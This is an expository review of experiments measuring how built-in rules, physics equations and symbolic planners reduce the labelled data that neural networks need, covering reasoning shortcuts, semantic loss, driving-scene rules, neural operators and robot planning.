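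### Shortcuts as symmetries

A swap that leaves every exclusive-or label unchanged is a symmetry of the rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses such symmetries to find shortcuts before training. In one example, the digits are 0 to 3 and the training data contains only the pairs 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, both labelled 3. Each pair can be reversed, and the two pairs can be exchanged, so eight ways of naming the digits fit the data. Two concept labels are enough to identify the correct one, because labelling the 0s also determines the 3s, and labelling the 1s then determines the 2s.

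Checking whether two names can be swapped does not catch every ambiguity. Suppose three clusters must be consecutive numbers on a clock that shows only 0, 1 and 2. Swapping any two names breaks the rule, but moving all three names one step round the clock does not. Labelling one cluster removes this ambiguity because it fixes the other two names.

In general, if k wrong namings fit and there are r possible names, the learner needs at least log(k + 1)/log r concept labels, rounded up, and at most one for each concept in doubt. These counts assume perfect clusters, so that one label is enough to name every image of a concept. Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program still took about half a second or less on eight tasks from rsbench, a set of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts. The table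 shows five of these tasks.

| Task | Concepts to name | Wrong namings | Wrong namings if no two concepts share a name | Concepts to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of a few pairs of digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even pairs and odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapes and colours (reduced version) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | 21 |

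The labels in the last column remove all the wrong namings, including those in which concepts share a name. For the driving scenes, that means labelling all 21 concepts, so the rules would save no concept labels. This is probably too pessimistic, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples to describe each task without digits, and the full training data could rule out more namings. He and Li counted 74,240 namings for the driving rules, with 15 of the 21 concepts in doubt.

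The even-and-odd task shows that a good rule can fail because of the data. The rule is ordinary addition, but the network trains on only a few pairs of digits, either both even or both odd. The even pairs are 0 with 6, 2 with 8, 4 with 6 and 4 with 8. The network can read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 and still get all four sums right. If it reads the odd digits correctly, it will then add 2 and 1 and get 8, because it reads the 2 as a 7.

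### Why some classes take longer to learn

Even when only one naming of the concepts is valid, a task can teach some concepts much better than others. Wang and colleagues give the example of labelling a pair of digits with the larger one. The rule is M-unambiguous, because when the two digits are equal, the label is that digit. But if the network reads a 0 as a 1, the answer changes only when the other digit is also 0, which happens one time in ten. If it reads a 9 as an 8, the answer changes unless the other digit is a 9. Training therefore corrects mistakes about 9s far more often.

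Wang and colleagues calculated the largest possible error on each digit for a given error on the answers. When all ten digits are equally common, this maximum is highest for 0, which was also the hardest digit to learn in their experiment. If all ten answers are equally common instead, 0 becomes the easiest. An answer of 0 requires two 0s, so its probability is the square of the share of 0s. For this probability to be one tenth, almost a third of the digits must be 0s.

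The same reasoning lets a program estimate from the answers alone how common each digit is. The remedy uses these estimates to assign provisional labels to a batch of images. The labels must satisfy the rule, stay close to the network's predictions and occur in roughly the estimated proportions. The network then trains on these labels, so the method needs more computation but no extra annotation.

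With 3,000 training examples, each showing three digits, the remedy raised average accuracy on single digits from 84% to 96%. With four digits per example, accuracy rose from 74% to 78%, and with five it stayed at 60%. The largest of five digits is 0 in only one in 100,000 examples, so a training set of 3,000 almost never contains the one answer that identifies a 0 for certain. On photographs of two objects, labelled with the nearest category that covers both, the remedy raised accuracy from 70% to 80%. The published version, *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Tsamoura, Wang and Roth, 2025), reports improvements of up to 14%.

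### A handful of concept labels

A more direct remedy is to label some concepts, which Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) do with prototypes in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their network maps each image to a point in an abstract space, and the point for a concept's labelled image serves as that concept's prototype. The closer a new image's point is to a prototype, the higher the probability the network assigns to that concept.

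During training, the rule may allow several concepts for an unlabelled image. In an ordinary network, the strength of the training signal for each concept depends only on the rule, but the prototypes give more weight to concepts that the image already resembles. In one example, with a picture of a dog, the signal was about 2 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.0005 for "shark", compared with about 1 for each in an ordinary network.

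Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image of each digit for the even-and-odd task, which had 6,720 training pairs. Without these labels, DeepProbLog read 8% of digits correctly, slightly worse than guessing. It reached 64% when pretrained on the ten labelled images and many altered copies of them, and 97% with prototypes. Both of these versions had the same ten labels, so the prototypes account for most of the 33-point difference.

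On the task with shapes and colours, the labels mattered more than the method. DeepProbLog recognised 39% of the concepts without labels, 92% after pretraining and 94% with prototypes. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and false detections, fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no label and to 0.42 when two had none.

Real driving scenes proved much harder. BDD-OIA contains about 22,500 frames, and the researchers labelled 126 of them for all 21 concepts, or 2,646 yes-or-no annotations. The F1 score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the results varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain. The network did merge fewer concepts. Part of the problem is that annotators marked a pedestrian only if the pedestrian caused the car to stop, so someone crossing in front of a car waiting at a red light doesn't count. A network that recognises pedestrians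 perfectly would therefore score badly.

### What the other remedies cost

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also compared prototypes with earlier remedies on the even-and-odd task. Reconstruction trains the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts, which discourages it from merging different digits. An entropy term rewards the network for spreading its predictions over all the digits. They also tried labelling every 4 and every 9 in the training data. They applied each remedy to DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a system based on fuzzy logic. The table gives F1 scores for the digits. Its label counts assume that all kinds of training pair are equally common.

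| Remedy | Digit labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy term | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | About 3,400 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three together | About 3,400 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In theory, labelling two digits should have been enough. Once the network can recognise the 4s, the sums determine 6 and 8, and these determine 0 and 2. Takemura and colleagues' program also needed only two labelled concepts to remove every wrong naming in this task. The poor scores with thousands of labels suggest that training failed to find the one naming that fits, as it sometimes fails to find the solution of a physical equation. Proving that a rule has a single solution therefore does not guarantee that training will find it.

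Reconstruction needs no annotation, but it requires a second network and more computation. It also can't correct a consistent swap. In exclusive-or, a network that labels every 0 as a 1 can learn to draw a 0 whenever the concept is 1, and its pictures will be just as good.

Training on several tasks uses more final answers in place of concept labels. He and Li combined two tasks, finding remainders after division by 3 and after division by 4. Networks trained on one task read 53% and 60% of digits correctly, while networks trained on both read 97% to 99% correctly. But combining remainders after division by 2 and by 3 still left 16 possible ways to name the digits, and accuracy reached only 72%. The extra task has to rule out the other namings that remain, and a constraint solver can check whether it does before anyone collects the answers.

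For the self-driving car, the emergency rule could serve as the extra task. If training includes emergency scenes of all four kinds, labelled "go" exactly when there is no pedestrian, the network has to detect pedestrians correctly. Only four of the 27 readings then remain, and the three wrong ones differ from the correct one only in whether they report a red light in scenes with a pedestrian. However, someone has to record and label the emergency drives.

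Writing richer rules takes an expert's time instead of annotation. The simplest rule to add is that no two concepts share a name, which removed every wrong naming in two of Takemura and colleagues' eight tasks. It does not help with exclusive-or, where the swapped naming already uses both names. The designer must also be sure that an added rule is true, because a false one could exclude the right naming.

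### When right answers are enough

Wrong concepts are harmless if the system only applies the same rule to the same kind of input and nobody uses the concepts directly. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will still compute the exclusive-or of two digits correctly. If someone reuses it to tell whether three digits contain an odd number of 1s, every answer will be wrong, because flipping all three digits turns an odd count of 1s into an even one and vice versa. With four digits, the answers will be correct again because flipping all of them leaves an odd count odd and an even count even.

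For a fixed task, it is therefore fair to measure the data saving on final answers alone. If the concepts have to support explanations, safety checks or new rules, the test must also measure whether the system has learned them correctly, and the comparison must include the effort of labelling them. For exclusive-or, one concept label identifies the 0s, which no number of final answers can do.

Accuracy on answers can also mislead when choosing between systems. He and Li found that standard abductive learning got 75% of the driving decisions and 67% of the concepts right on BDD-OIA. A variant that keeps several candidate explanations instead of one got only 61% of the decisions right but 88% of the concepts. Comparing only the decisions would have led to choosing the system that was worse at recognising what was on the road. Testing the concepts takes far fewer labels than training on them,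 since a random sample of about 400 is enough to estimate their accuracy to within five percentage points.

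## Controlled experiments on perception and physical prediction

Some experiments train similar models with and without built-in domain knowledge. An early one, on video, used no labels to train the model with the knowledge.

### Tracking a pillow by the law of gravity

Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, filmed a pillow flying across the view of a laptop webcam. They wanted a network to find its height in each frame. They recorded 65 throws, a total of 602 images, and trained the network without telling it any of the heights. Instead, they used the fact that the height of a thrown object follows a parabola whose curvature depends only on gravity:

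y(t) = y₀ + v₀t + ½at², with a = −9.8 metres per second squared

The network looks at one frame at a time and outputs a number. For every five successive frames, the training program finds the starting height y₀ and speed v₀ that bring a parabola of this curvature closest to the network's five outputs. The loss is the total distance that remains:

loss = Σ |ŷᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's output for frame i, and ŷᵢ is the height of the fitted parabola at that moment.

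The camera took ten frames a second, so under gravity the object's height in each frame is 4.9 centimetres above the average of its heights in the frames just before and after. A network that gave the same height for all five frames would have a loss of about 0.39 metres. To do better, its output has to track something in the pictures that moves like a falling object. The law doesn't determine which height counts as zero, so the network's heights can all be off by the same amount.

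Stewart and Ermon marked the true heights by hand to test the network. Its outputs had a correlation of 90.1% with these heights, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labels and an expected 12.1% for random outputs. The network trained on labels had a somewhat easier task, because it predicted heights in pixels and didn't have to account for the pillow's distance from the camera. The formula printed in the paper omits a factor of ½. This omission would double all the predicted heights but wouldn't change the correlation.

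Training with the law instead of labels lowered the score by about four points, to 90.1%. Stewart and Ermon trained the supervised network at only one dataset size, so their results don't show how many labels the law saved. The supervised network might have reached 90.1% with a few dozen labels.

### Trivial solutions

Stewart and Ermon next tracked a man walking across the picture, assuming that he moves at a constant speed over short periods. This assumption doesn't involve gravity, so a network can satisfy it by giving the same position for every frame, since a speed of zero is also constant. Their network always learned this useless answer unless they prevented it.

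They added two terms to the loss. One rewards outputs that vary within a sequence. Because the network could increase this reward without limit by making its outputs larger, the other term penalises outputs outside the range from 0 to 10. With both terms, the network's predicted positions had a correlation of 95.4% with the true ones, compared with 80.5% for the same network trained on labels.

This result does not mean the law is better than labels. The supervised network scored 99.8% on its training images, so it had memorised the 11 recordings. Stewart and Ermon would expect a well-trained supervised network to be almost perfect. The test was also lenient because it rescaled and shifted the outputs separately for each recording, so the network didn't need a consistent scale across scenes.

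A third experiment used a logical rule. Each picture contained up to four video-game characters, and Mario was always present if Peach was. Two networks had to learn to detect Peach and Mario from this rule alone. They could satisfy it by reporting both characters in every picture, so Stewart and Ermon added terms that reward varied outputs and penalise a change of answer when the picture is reflected. A reasoning shortcut still remained, in which the second network was right about Mario when Peach was present and wrong whenever she was absent. Stewart and Ermon removed this shortcut by making each network base its answer on a single small region of the picture. The networks then described all 128 test pictures correctly, but training failed if any of the three extra terms was missing.

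Much of the knowledge in these experiments is therefore in the extra terms, and someone has to work out which terms each task needs. Stewart and Ermon acknowledge that this can take a lot of time, but unlike labelling, the work does not grow with the number of images.

Hoernle and colleagues found something similar with handwritten digits in their MultiplexNet study. They showed their model groups of four images, two digits followed by the two digits of their sum, without labelling any of them. In the five best runs, selected by the loss on held-out data, the model read an average of 97.5% of new digits correctly. The results depended heavily on the random starting weights. Someone also had to know the digits to arrange the images into correct sums.

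### Few labels and many unlabelled images

The semantic loss experiments kept some labels and varied how many. Xu and colleagues tested the rule that each image has exactly one class on three datasets: MNIST; FASHION, a harder set of clothing pictures; and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives accuracy on new images. The entropy term rewards confident outputs without encoding the rule.

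| Dataset and number of labels | Labelled images only | Entropy term | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 78.5% | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 94.3% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, all | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| FASHION, 100 | 69.5% | – | 86.7% |
| FASHION, 500 | 78.1% | – | 89.5% |
| FASHION, 1,000 | 80.9% | – | 89.7% |
| FASHION, all | 89.9% | – | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 77.1% | – | 81.8% |
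| CIFAR-10, all | 91.0% | – | 90.9% |

On FASHION, the network with semantic loss did better with 100 labels than the ordinary network did with 1,000, so the rule and the unlabelled images together reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of ten. With 500 labels, it nearly matched the ordinary network trained on all 50,000. It did not need fewer images, though, because it also trained on the unlabelled ones, which the ordinary network ignored.

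The entropy term is a fairer baseline because it also uses the unlabelled images. On MNIST it accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement at both 100 and 1,000 labels. The remaining gap is small, but at this level of accuracy even a small gain takes many more labels. Semantic loss with 100 labels did as well as the entropy term with 1,000, which would be a tenfold saving in labels. However, the results varied by about half a point between runs, and a score half a point lower would reduce the saving to about sixfold. Xu and colleagues did not report the entropy term on the two harder datasets and ran CIFAR-10 only once, so the rule's own contribution there is unknown.

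The label counts also exclude the labels used for tuning. Xu and colleagues set aside 10,000 training images for validation, 100 times the size of the smallest labelled set. Someone who had only 100 labels could not tune the system this way.

When every image is labeled, the rule makes no difference, because the labels already give one class per image and a network that fits them satisfies the rule almost perfectly. More complicated rules can still help even with full labels. Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict how people would rank four kinds of sushi from how they ranked six others, using complete rankings from 3,000 people. Adding a penalty for impossible rankings, such as those with two kinds in first place, raised the share of entirely correct predictions from 1% to 14%.

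But the baseline is very weak. Four items have 24 possible rankings, so picking one at random would be right about 4% of the time. The ordinary network did worse than that because 97% of its outputs were not valid rankings. A stronger baseline would keep the ordinary network and choose the valid ranking that best matches its output.

Hoernle and colleagues found only a small effect on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs divided into 100 classes and 20 broader groups. All the training images had labels, and the rule required the network to assign a high probability to one group even when it did not assign a high probability to any one class. Accuracy on groups rose from 84.0% to 85.4%, and accuracy on classes fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

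In *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2026) apply rules during prediction as well as training. Their neurosymbolic energy-based models give each possible answer an energy, which is low if the answer agrees with both the network's output and the rules. The system then searches for the answer with the lowest energy. In tests on variations of seven datasets, they report that this method improved label efficiency in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Since the rules can also correct the network's answers, comparing the full system with the network alone doesn't show how much the network itself improved.

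### Road scenes with 243 rules

ROAD-R is a more realistic test. It is based on ROAD, a set of 22 videos from a car driving around Oxford. According to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), annotators drew 560,000 boxes around road users and other objects in 122,000 frames and attached 1.7 million labels, about three per box, describing what each object is, what it is doing and where. In *ROAD-R* (2022), Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues added logical requirements and found that the best detectors of the time often violated them.

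Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, turned 243 requirements into a penalty using three kinds of fuzzy logic. A typical requirement is that an object can't be both moving and stopped, which can be written as "not moving or not stopped". If the detector gives "moving" a score of 0.9 and "stopped" a score of 0.2, the two parts of this requirement have truth values of 0.1 and 0.8. Gödel logic takes the larger value, 0.8. Łukasiewicz logic adds them and gets 0.9, and product logic gets 0.82. The penalty is one minus the average truth value over all the requirements and candidate boxes. A direct implementation would need more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory, but Stoian and colleagues used less than 25 by processing only the labels that appear in each requirement.

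They then trained the same detector with different shares of the labelled data. The scores are mean average precision, a standard detection measure on which 100 is perfect.

| Share of labelled data | No rules | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.5 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| 20% | 26.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| 50% | 31.6 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 |
| 75% | 33.6 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
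| 100% | 33.4 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 33.3 |

The largest gain came from using Gödel logic with 20% of the data. By interpolation, the detector without rules would need about 43% of the data to reach the same score, or about twice as much. At 10%, the factor is about 1.7. Product logic barely reduced the data needed at either size, although it expressed the same rules. With all the data, one version raised the score, one made almost no difference and one lowered it.

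These savings are probably somewhat overstated. The official test set is not public, so Stoian and colleagues report results on the validation set, at whichever stage of training gave the best score. They also compare the best of three penalties with a single baseline, which gives the penalties more chances of a lucky result. The baseline scored slightly lower with all the data than with 75% of it, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

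Adding unlabelled video increased the gain a little. With 10% of the data labelled and another 10% unlabelled, the best penalty raised the score 2.75 points above the baseline, compared with 1.85 without the unlabelled video. The resulting score was roughly what the baseline reached with twice as many labels. Stoian and colleagues applied the penalty only after a period of ordinary training, because it depends on the detector's own outputs.

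People wrote the 243 requirements by hand. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, instead used language models to translate written descriptions into logical formulas. The formulas were often similar to those of human experts, and those with valid syntax could lead to good predictions, but their quality depended on how detailed the description was. A formula that is too permissive lets wrong answers through, but one that is too strict can be worse, because it can permanently exclude a correct answer if the output layer enforces it.

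### Adding rules in steps

The ROAD-R experiment always used all the rules, but Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano (2020), in *Injecting Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks*, varied both the number of rules and the amount of data. The task was to complete a ten-by-ten Latin square, a grid in which each number from 1 to 10 appears once in every row and column. The network receives a partly filled grid and proposes one more entry, which counts as correct if a conventional solver can still complete the grid.

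Silvestri and colleagues trained one network on examples alone, one with a penalty for breaking the row rule, and one with a penalty for breaking the row or column rule. They made the training examples by removing entries from completed grids one at a time. With about 730,000 examples from 10,000 grids, each added rule increased the share of correct proposals, and the row rule alone gave about half of the total improvement.

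They then cut the number of examples to 300,000 and to 50,000. The network without rules got much worse, but the one with both rules got only slightly worse. This is probably because each label identifies one good entry, while the penalty covers every possible entry. The penalty is partly wrong, because it also encourages entries that break no rule yet but make the grid impossible to complete. The labels compensate for this because they all come from finished grids.

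In another test, they kept the number of examples at about 700,000 but took them from only 1,000 or 100 completed grids. A grid has 100 entries, so 100 grids can yield 700,000 examples only if the program takes each one apart in at least 70 different orders. The three training sets therefore had almost the same number of examples, but the smallest contained a hundredth as many solutions as the largest. The gap between the networks was again large, and the network with both rules still did well with 100 grids.

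Silvestri and colleagues also tested applying the rules only during prediction. Ruling out entries that repeat a number greatly improved random guessing but barely helped the trained networks, including the one trained without the rules. That network's remaining mistakes were mostly entries that repeated no number but made a full solution impossible. At least on the largest dataset, applying the rules only during prediction could not replace training with them.

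The experiment is unusually well controlled, since the networks differ only in the penalty and its weight. But the two rules define the task completely, so a conventional solver can complete these grids without any examples. Silvestri and colleagues argue that past solutions to practical problems, such as timetables, also reflect preferences that nobody has written down. Their grids contained no such preferences, so the experiment didn't test whether the network would learn them.

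### A reactor with known equations

Physical prediction raises a similar problem when the equations already determine the answer. In *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Entropy Prediction in Heterogeneous Systems*, Sahoo and Patra (2026) trained networks to predict conditions in a stirred chemical reactor during its first 500 seconds. They simulated the concentration and temperature at 5,001 moments, added noise and used 70% of the readings for training. Training also penalized the physics-informed network for violating the reactor's equations. With all the training data, its average concentration error was 0.42%, compared with 4.3% for an ordinary network.

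They then trained both networks on between 5% and 100% of the training data. They report that the physics-informed network kept its error at or below 2% with 30% of the data, while the ordinary network needed at least 70% to do as well. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 2.3. They say the physics-informed network kept more than 90% of its accuracy, but an error of 2% is nearly five times its error when trained on all the data.

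The figures for the ordinary network contradict each other. If its error is 4.3% with all the data, it should not reach 2% with 70% of the data. A second task in the same paper, tracking the uncertainty of stock returns, has the same problem. The ordinary network's squared error is 0.0094 with all the data but supposedly falls to 0.005 with 70% of it. The physics-informed network is better by either set of figures, but the factor of 2.3 is unreliable.

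The reactor is also a poor test of how much data physics can save. The loss contained the exact equations, all their constants and the starting conditions, which together determine the whole solution. Sahoo and Patra generated their data by solving these same equations, so in principle the network trained with this loss needed no readings. The ordinary network had plenty of data even with 30% of the training set, which is about 1,050 readings of a smooth curve, or two per second. A standard smoothing method would have been a useful additional baseline.

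### Pretraining on an equation

Solving an equation once with a conventional program is often easy, but training a neural operator to predict the solution for any starting state takes a lot of computation because each training label is a full simulation. *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators* (Zhang and Liang, 2026) tested whether the equation can replace some of these simulations.

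Zhang and Liang's method, physics-informed initialisation, has two stages. The network first trains on unlabelled starting states, with a loss that measures only how far its predictions violate the equation and its initial and boundary conditions. It then trains on labelled simulations, without the physics loss. The baseline has the same architecture but starts from random weights, and it trains on the same labelled examples with the same settings as in the second stage. Zhang and Liang compared the two at several label counts on six benchmarks. The third column converts their percentages into data savings.

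| Benchmark | Labels saved | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | 90% | 10 |
| Compressible flow in one dimension | 80% | 5 |
| Flow through porous material | 70% | 3.3 |
| Navier–Stokes flow in two dimensions | about 33% | 1.5 |
| Air flow around aerofoils | 25% | 1.3 |
| Reaction and diffusion in one dimension | no figure | – |

For the last benchmark, Zhang and Liang report only that the baseline needed substantially more labels. The tests on compressible flow and aerofoils used simplified versions of the true equations, so approximate physics can also save data.

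On Burgers' equation, the gap in error narrows as labels are added, but the saving does not disappear. With 1,000 labels the errors were 0.045 with pretraining and 0.132 without. With 10,000 labels they were 0.022 and 0.048. Pretraining with 1,000 labels therefore still did slightly better than the baseline with ten times as many. On an additional benchmark, reaction and diffusion in two dimensions, the saving did run out:

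| Labelled simulations | Error without pretraining | Error with pretraining | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.146 | 0.136 | 1.2 |
| 600 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 1.1 |
| 900 | 0.088 | 0.087 | about 1 |

The estimates come from interpolation between the baseline's scores, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

The savings with few labels may be partly due to extra training. Both networks go through the labelled data 500 times, in batches of up to 256 examples, so with 200 labels each network's weights are updated 500 times. Pretraining on 50,000 starting states for 50 passes gives the pretrained network about 9,800 more updates. The baseline might have done better if it had trained for longer.

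Extra updates can't explain the whole benefit, though. With 10,000 labels, the baseline gets about 20,000 updates on Burgers' equation. Adding five passes of pretraining, or about 980 updates, lowered its error from 0.048 to 0.031. At this dataset size, most of the improvement must come from the physics or from the extra starting states that the network was trained on.

Pretraining reduces the number of simulations needed but adds computation. On Burgers' equation, pretraining for 50 passes over 50,000 starting states took 757 seconds, while training on 10,000 labelled simulations took 1,903 seconds. Whether pretraining is worthwhile depends on how long each simulation takes.

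#### How to use the equation

Training on the physics loss alone, without any labelled simulations, gave an error of 0.118 on Burgers' equation, slightly lower than the baseline with 1,000 labels. On flow through porous material, it gave an error of 0.45, over three times that of the baseline with 9,000 labels. Pretraining on the physics loss still lowered the final error there from 0.137 to 0.123, so it can help even when the pretrained network is a poor solver.

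Pretraining on incomplete physics can also give a network a bad starting point for learning from labelled data. When Zhang and Liang pretrained a network only on boundary conditions, its error on Burgers' equation was still 0.9999 after training on 10,000 labelled simulations. A network that predicts zero everywhere satisfies those boundary conditions perfectly and has an error of 1. Their network seems to have reached the same kind of trivial solution as Stewart and Ermon's network for the walking man, but here even thousands of labels did not correct it.

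They also tried five ways of combining the physics loss with the labels. On Burgers' equation, none had a lower average error than labels alone at any of the four dataset sizes tested. One possible reason is that the physics loss is computed on a grid, so it is slightly inaccurate even when the equation is correct. Using this loss throughout training keeps pulling the network towards the inaccurate version, whereas pretraining only affects where the network starts. The two losses may also have been poorly weighted, so the result does not rule out joint training in general.

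Using the equation to choose which starting states to simulate didn't help either. The network was often wrong on states with a large physics residual, but those states were not necessarily the most useful for training. With 1,000 labels on Burgers' equation, networks trained on states chosen this way had average errors of 0.151 to 0.166, compared with 0.148 for networks trained on randomly chosen states.

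The choice of network can matter more than the built-in physics. Most of the results above come from a Fourier neural operator, which represents solutions as combinations of waves. On flow through porous material, it had an error of 0.123 with pretraining and 9,000 labels. A Laplace neural operator, which uses a different mathematical transform, had an error of 0.024 with 1,000 labels and no pretraining. Pretraining reduced its error further, to 0.021. Zhang and Liang did not design their study to compare architectures, and other settings may have differed. Still, changing the network would probably save more simulations on this problem than adding the equation.

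## Comparisons of planning and control systems

A robot that rebuilds a tower of blocks must choose which block to move next and how to move its arm. It can learn both from examples. If an explicit model of the task supplies the order of the moves, the robot needs demonstrations only of single movements. Roboticists mostly test this idea by comparing complete systems.

### Operators and plans

An operator describes an action symbolically by the conditions it requires and the effects it produces. Planning programs usually read operators written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998.

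The Towers of Hanoi puzzle needs only one operator. Discs of different sizes form a tower on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the tower on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never placing a disc on a smaller one. The operator moves disc x from y to z, where y and z can each be a disc or a peg, and every peg counts as larger than every disc:

- Conditions: x lies on y, nothing lies on x or z, and z is larger than x.
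- Effects: x lies on z instead of y, y is free, and z is no longer free.

The letters are variables, so the same operator covers every disc and a tower of any height.

A planner is a search program. The simplest version applies the operator to the starting arrangement in every way the conditions allow, does the same with each new arrangement, and stops when it reaches the goal. Each disc can be on any of three pegs, so three discs have 27 legal arrangements and four discs have 81. With so few arrangements, the search is almost instant.

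The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three discs and 15 with four. All the smaller discs must move to the spare peg before the largest disc can move, and then they must move again to go on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.

To turn a plan into motion, the designer pairs each operator with a controller, a trained network that converts sensor readings into arm movements. The planner picks the disc and its destination, and the controller carries out the move. A robot that can reliably move one disc can therefore complete a 15-move sequence that nobody has demonstrated. A network that imitates whole solutions has to learn more, because the sequence changes with the number of discs. The first move goes to the goal peg with three discs but to the spare peg with four.

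### Operators inferred from demonstrations

Writing operators by hand takes expertise in both the task and the planning language. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) infers them from demonstrations instead. Each demonstration shows one skill, such as moving a single block, and includes pictures of the scene before and after. A person labels the skill (MOVE, for example) and indicates which pictures show the same arrangement. The program joins the demonstrations into a graph whose points are arrangements and whose arrows are skills. A logic solver then searches for the simplest set of relations and operators that produces exactly this graph.

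For the Hanoi puzzle, the solver found one operator and two relations, labelled p1 and p2, which a person can recognise as "lies on" and "is larger than". It inferred the unwritten rule that a disc can't go on a smaller one from the graph, because it treats a missing arrow as an impossible move. Lorang and colleagues therefore assume that the graph is complete and free of errors. With three discs, a complete graph has 78 moves, counting each direction separately. Five demonstrations of single moves can't cover them all, so the headline figure of five demonstrations per skill seems to describe only the training of the arm movements.

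The operators also simplify that training. When the robot moves block 1 to platform 3, the controller receives the positions of only those two objects, measured from the robot's gripper. This builds in a symmetry, because shifting the whole scene doesn't change the controller's input. The program also splits the move into reaching for the block, grasping it, reaching the destination and letting go, and trains a small network for each step.

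In simulation, five demonstrations were enough for almost perfect stacking. On the Hanoi puzzle, three imitation-learning systems without a planner failed completely even after 500 full demonstrations, while the planner-based system solved it reliably. All its failures came from inaccurate movements rather than wrong plans.

All the systems did about equally well at loading or unloading a single pallet with a forklift, a task that requires no planning, no choice of relevant objects and no division into steps. The planner-based system's advantage on the other tasks must therefore come mainly from those three elements, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes. The choice of coordinates also favoured the planner-based system on some tasks, since the networks that imitated whole solutions received absolute positions.

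Lorang and colleagues then used the same skills, without retraining, on puzzles with up to seven blocks and five platforms. Training on five demonstrations gave limited results even with three blocks. But adding a few demonstrations of the reaching and placing steps on harder puzzles worked better than training from scratch on 30 demonstrations and used less data overall.

### A planner against a fine-tuned robot model

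The main rival approach is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Its developers pretrain it on a large collection of robot recordings, and users then fine-tune it on their own task. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model, Physical Intelligence's π0, with the planner-based system on a simulated Hanoi puzzle with numbered blocks and three platforms.

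π0 was fine-tuned on 300 episodes. Half were complete solutions with three of the four available blocks, and half started from random legal arrangements. The planner-based system trained on 50 demonstrations of picking up one block and placing it, and never saw a solved puzzle. Both systems received images from the same two cameras and readings from the arm's sensors. The planner-based system solved 95% of the three-block puzzles, compared with 34% for π0. With four blocks, which neither system had seen in a full solution, the planner-based system solved 78% and π0 solved none.

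A second version of π0 was trained on individual commands, such as "Pick the blue block". During the test it received a correct plan, one command at a time, but still solved no puzzles of either size.

The counts of 50 and 300 understate the difference in data. The 50 demonstrations contain 50 moves, while the 150 complete solutions alone contain at least 1,050. π0 therefore trained on more than 20 times as many moves, not counting its pretraining. But each system was trained with only one dataset size, so these numbers aren't enough to calculate a data saving.

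The planner-based system also took much less computation. It trained in 34 minutes and used 0.85 megajoules of energy, while each version of π0 took about 40 hours and used 65 to 69 megajoules on the same graphics card.

### What the comparison isolates

Duggan and colleagues also tested single moves, which lets us estimate how much of the gap comes from unreliable movements. If a system completes a fraction p of single moves and its failures are independent, it should complete a fraction p⁷ of three-block puzzles and p¹⁵ of four-block puzzles. The expected figures in this table come from that calculation.

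| | Single moves | Three blocks, expected | Three blocks, observed | Four blocks, expected | Four blocks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-based system | 99% | 93% | 95% | 86% | 78% |
| π0, one instruction | 87% | 38% | 34% | 12% | 0% |
| π0, correct plan | 59.6% | 3% | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% |

With three blocks, the difference in single-move reliability is enough to explain almost all of the gap between 95% and 34%. This is consistent with Duggan and colleagues' observation that π0 failed mostly because of inaccurate movements rather than errors in the order of moves. The calculation is rough because π0's failures were not evenly spread. Many runs failed within the first four of the 14 picks and placements, and most of those that got further finished the puzzle.

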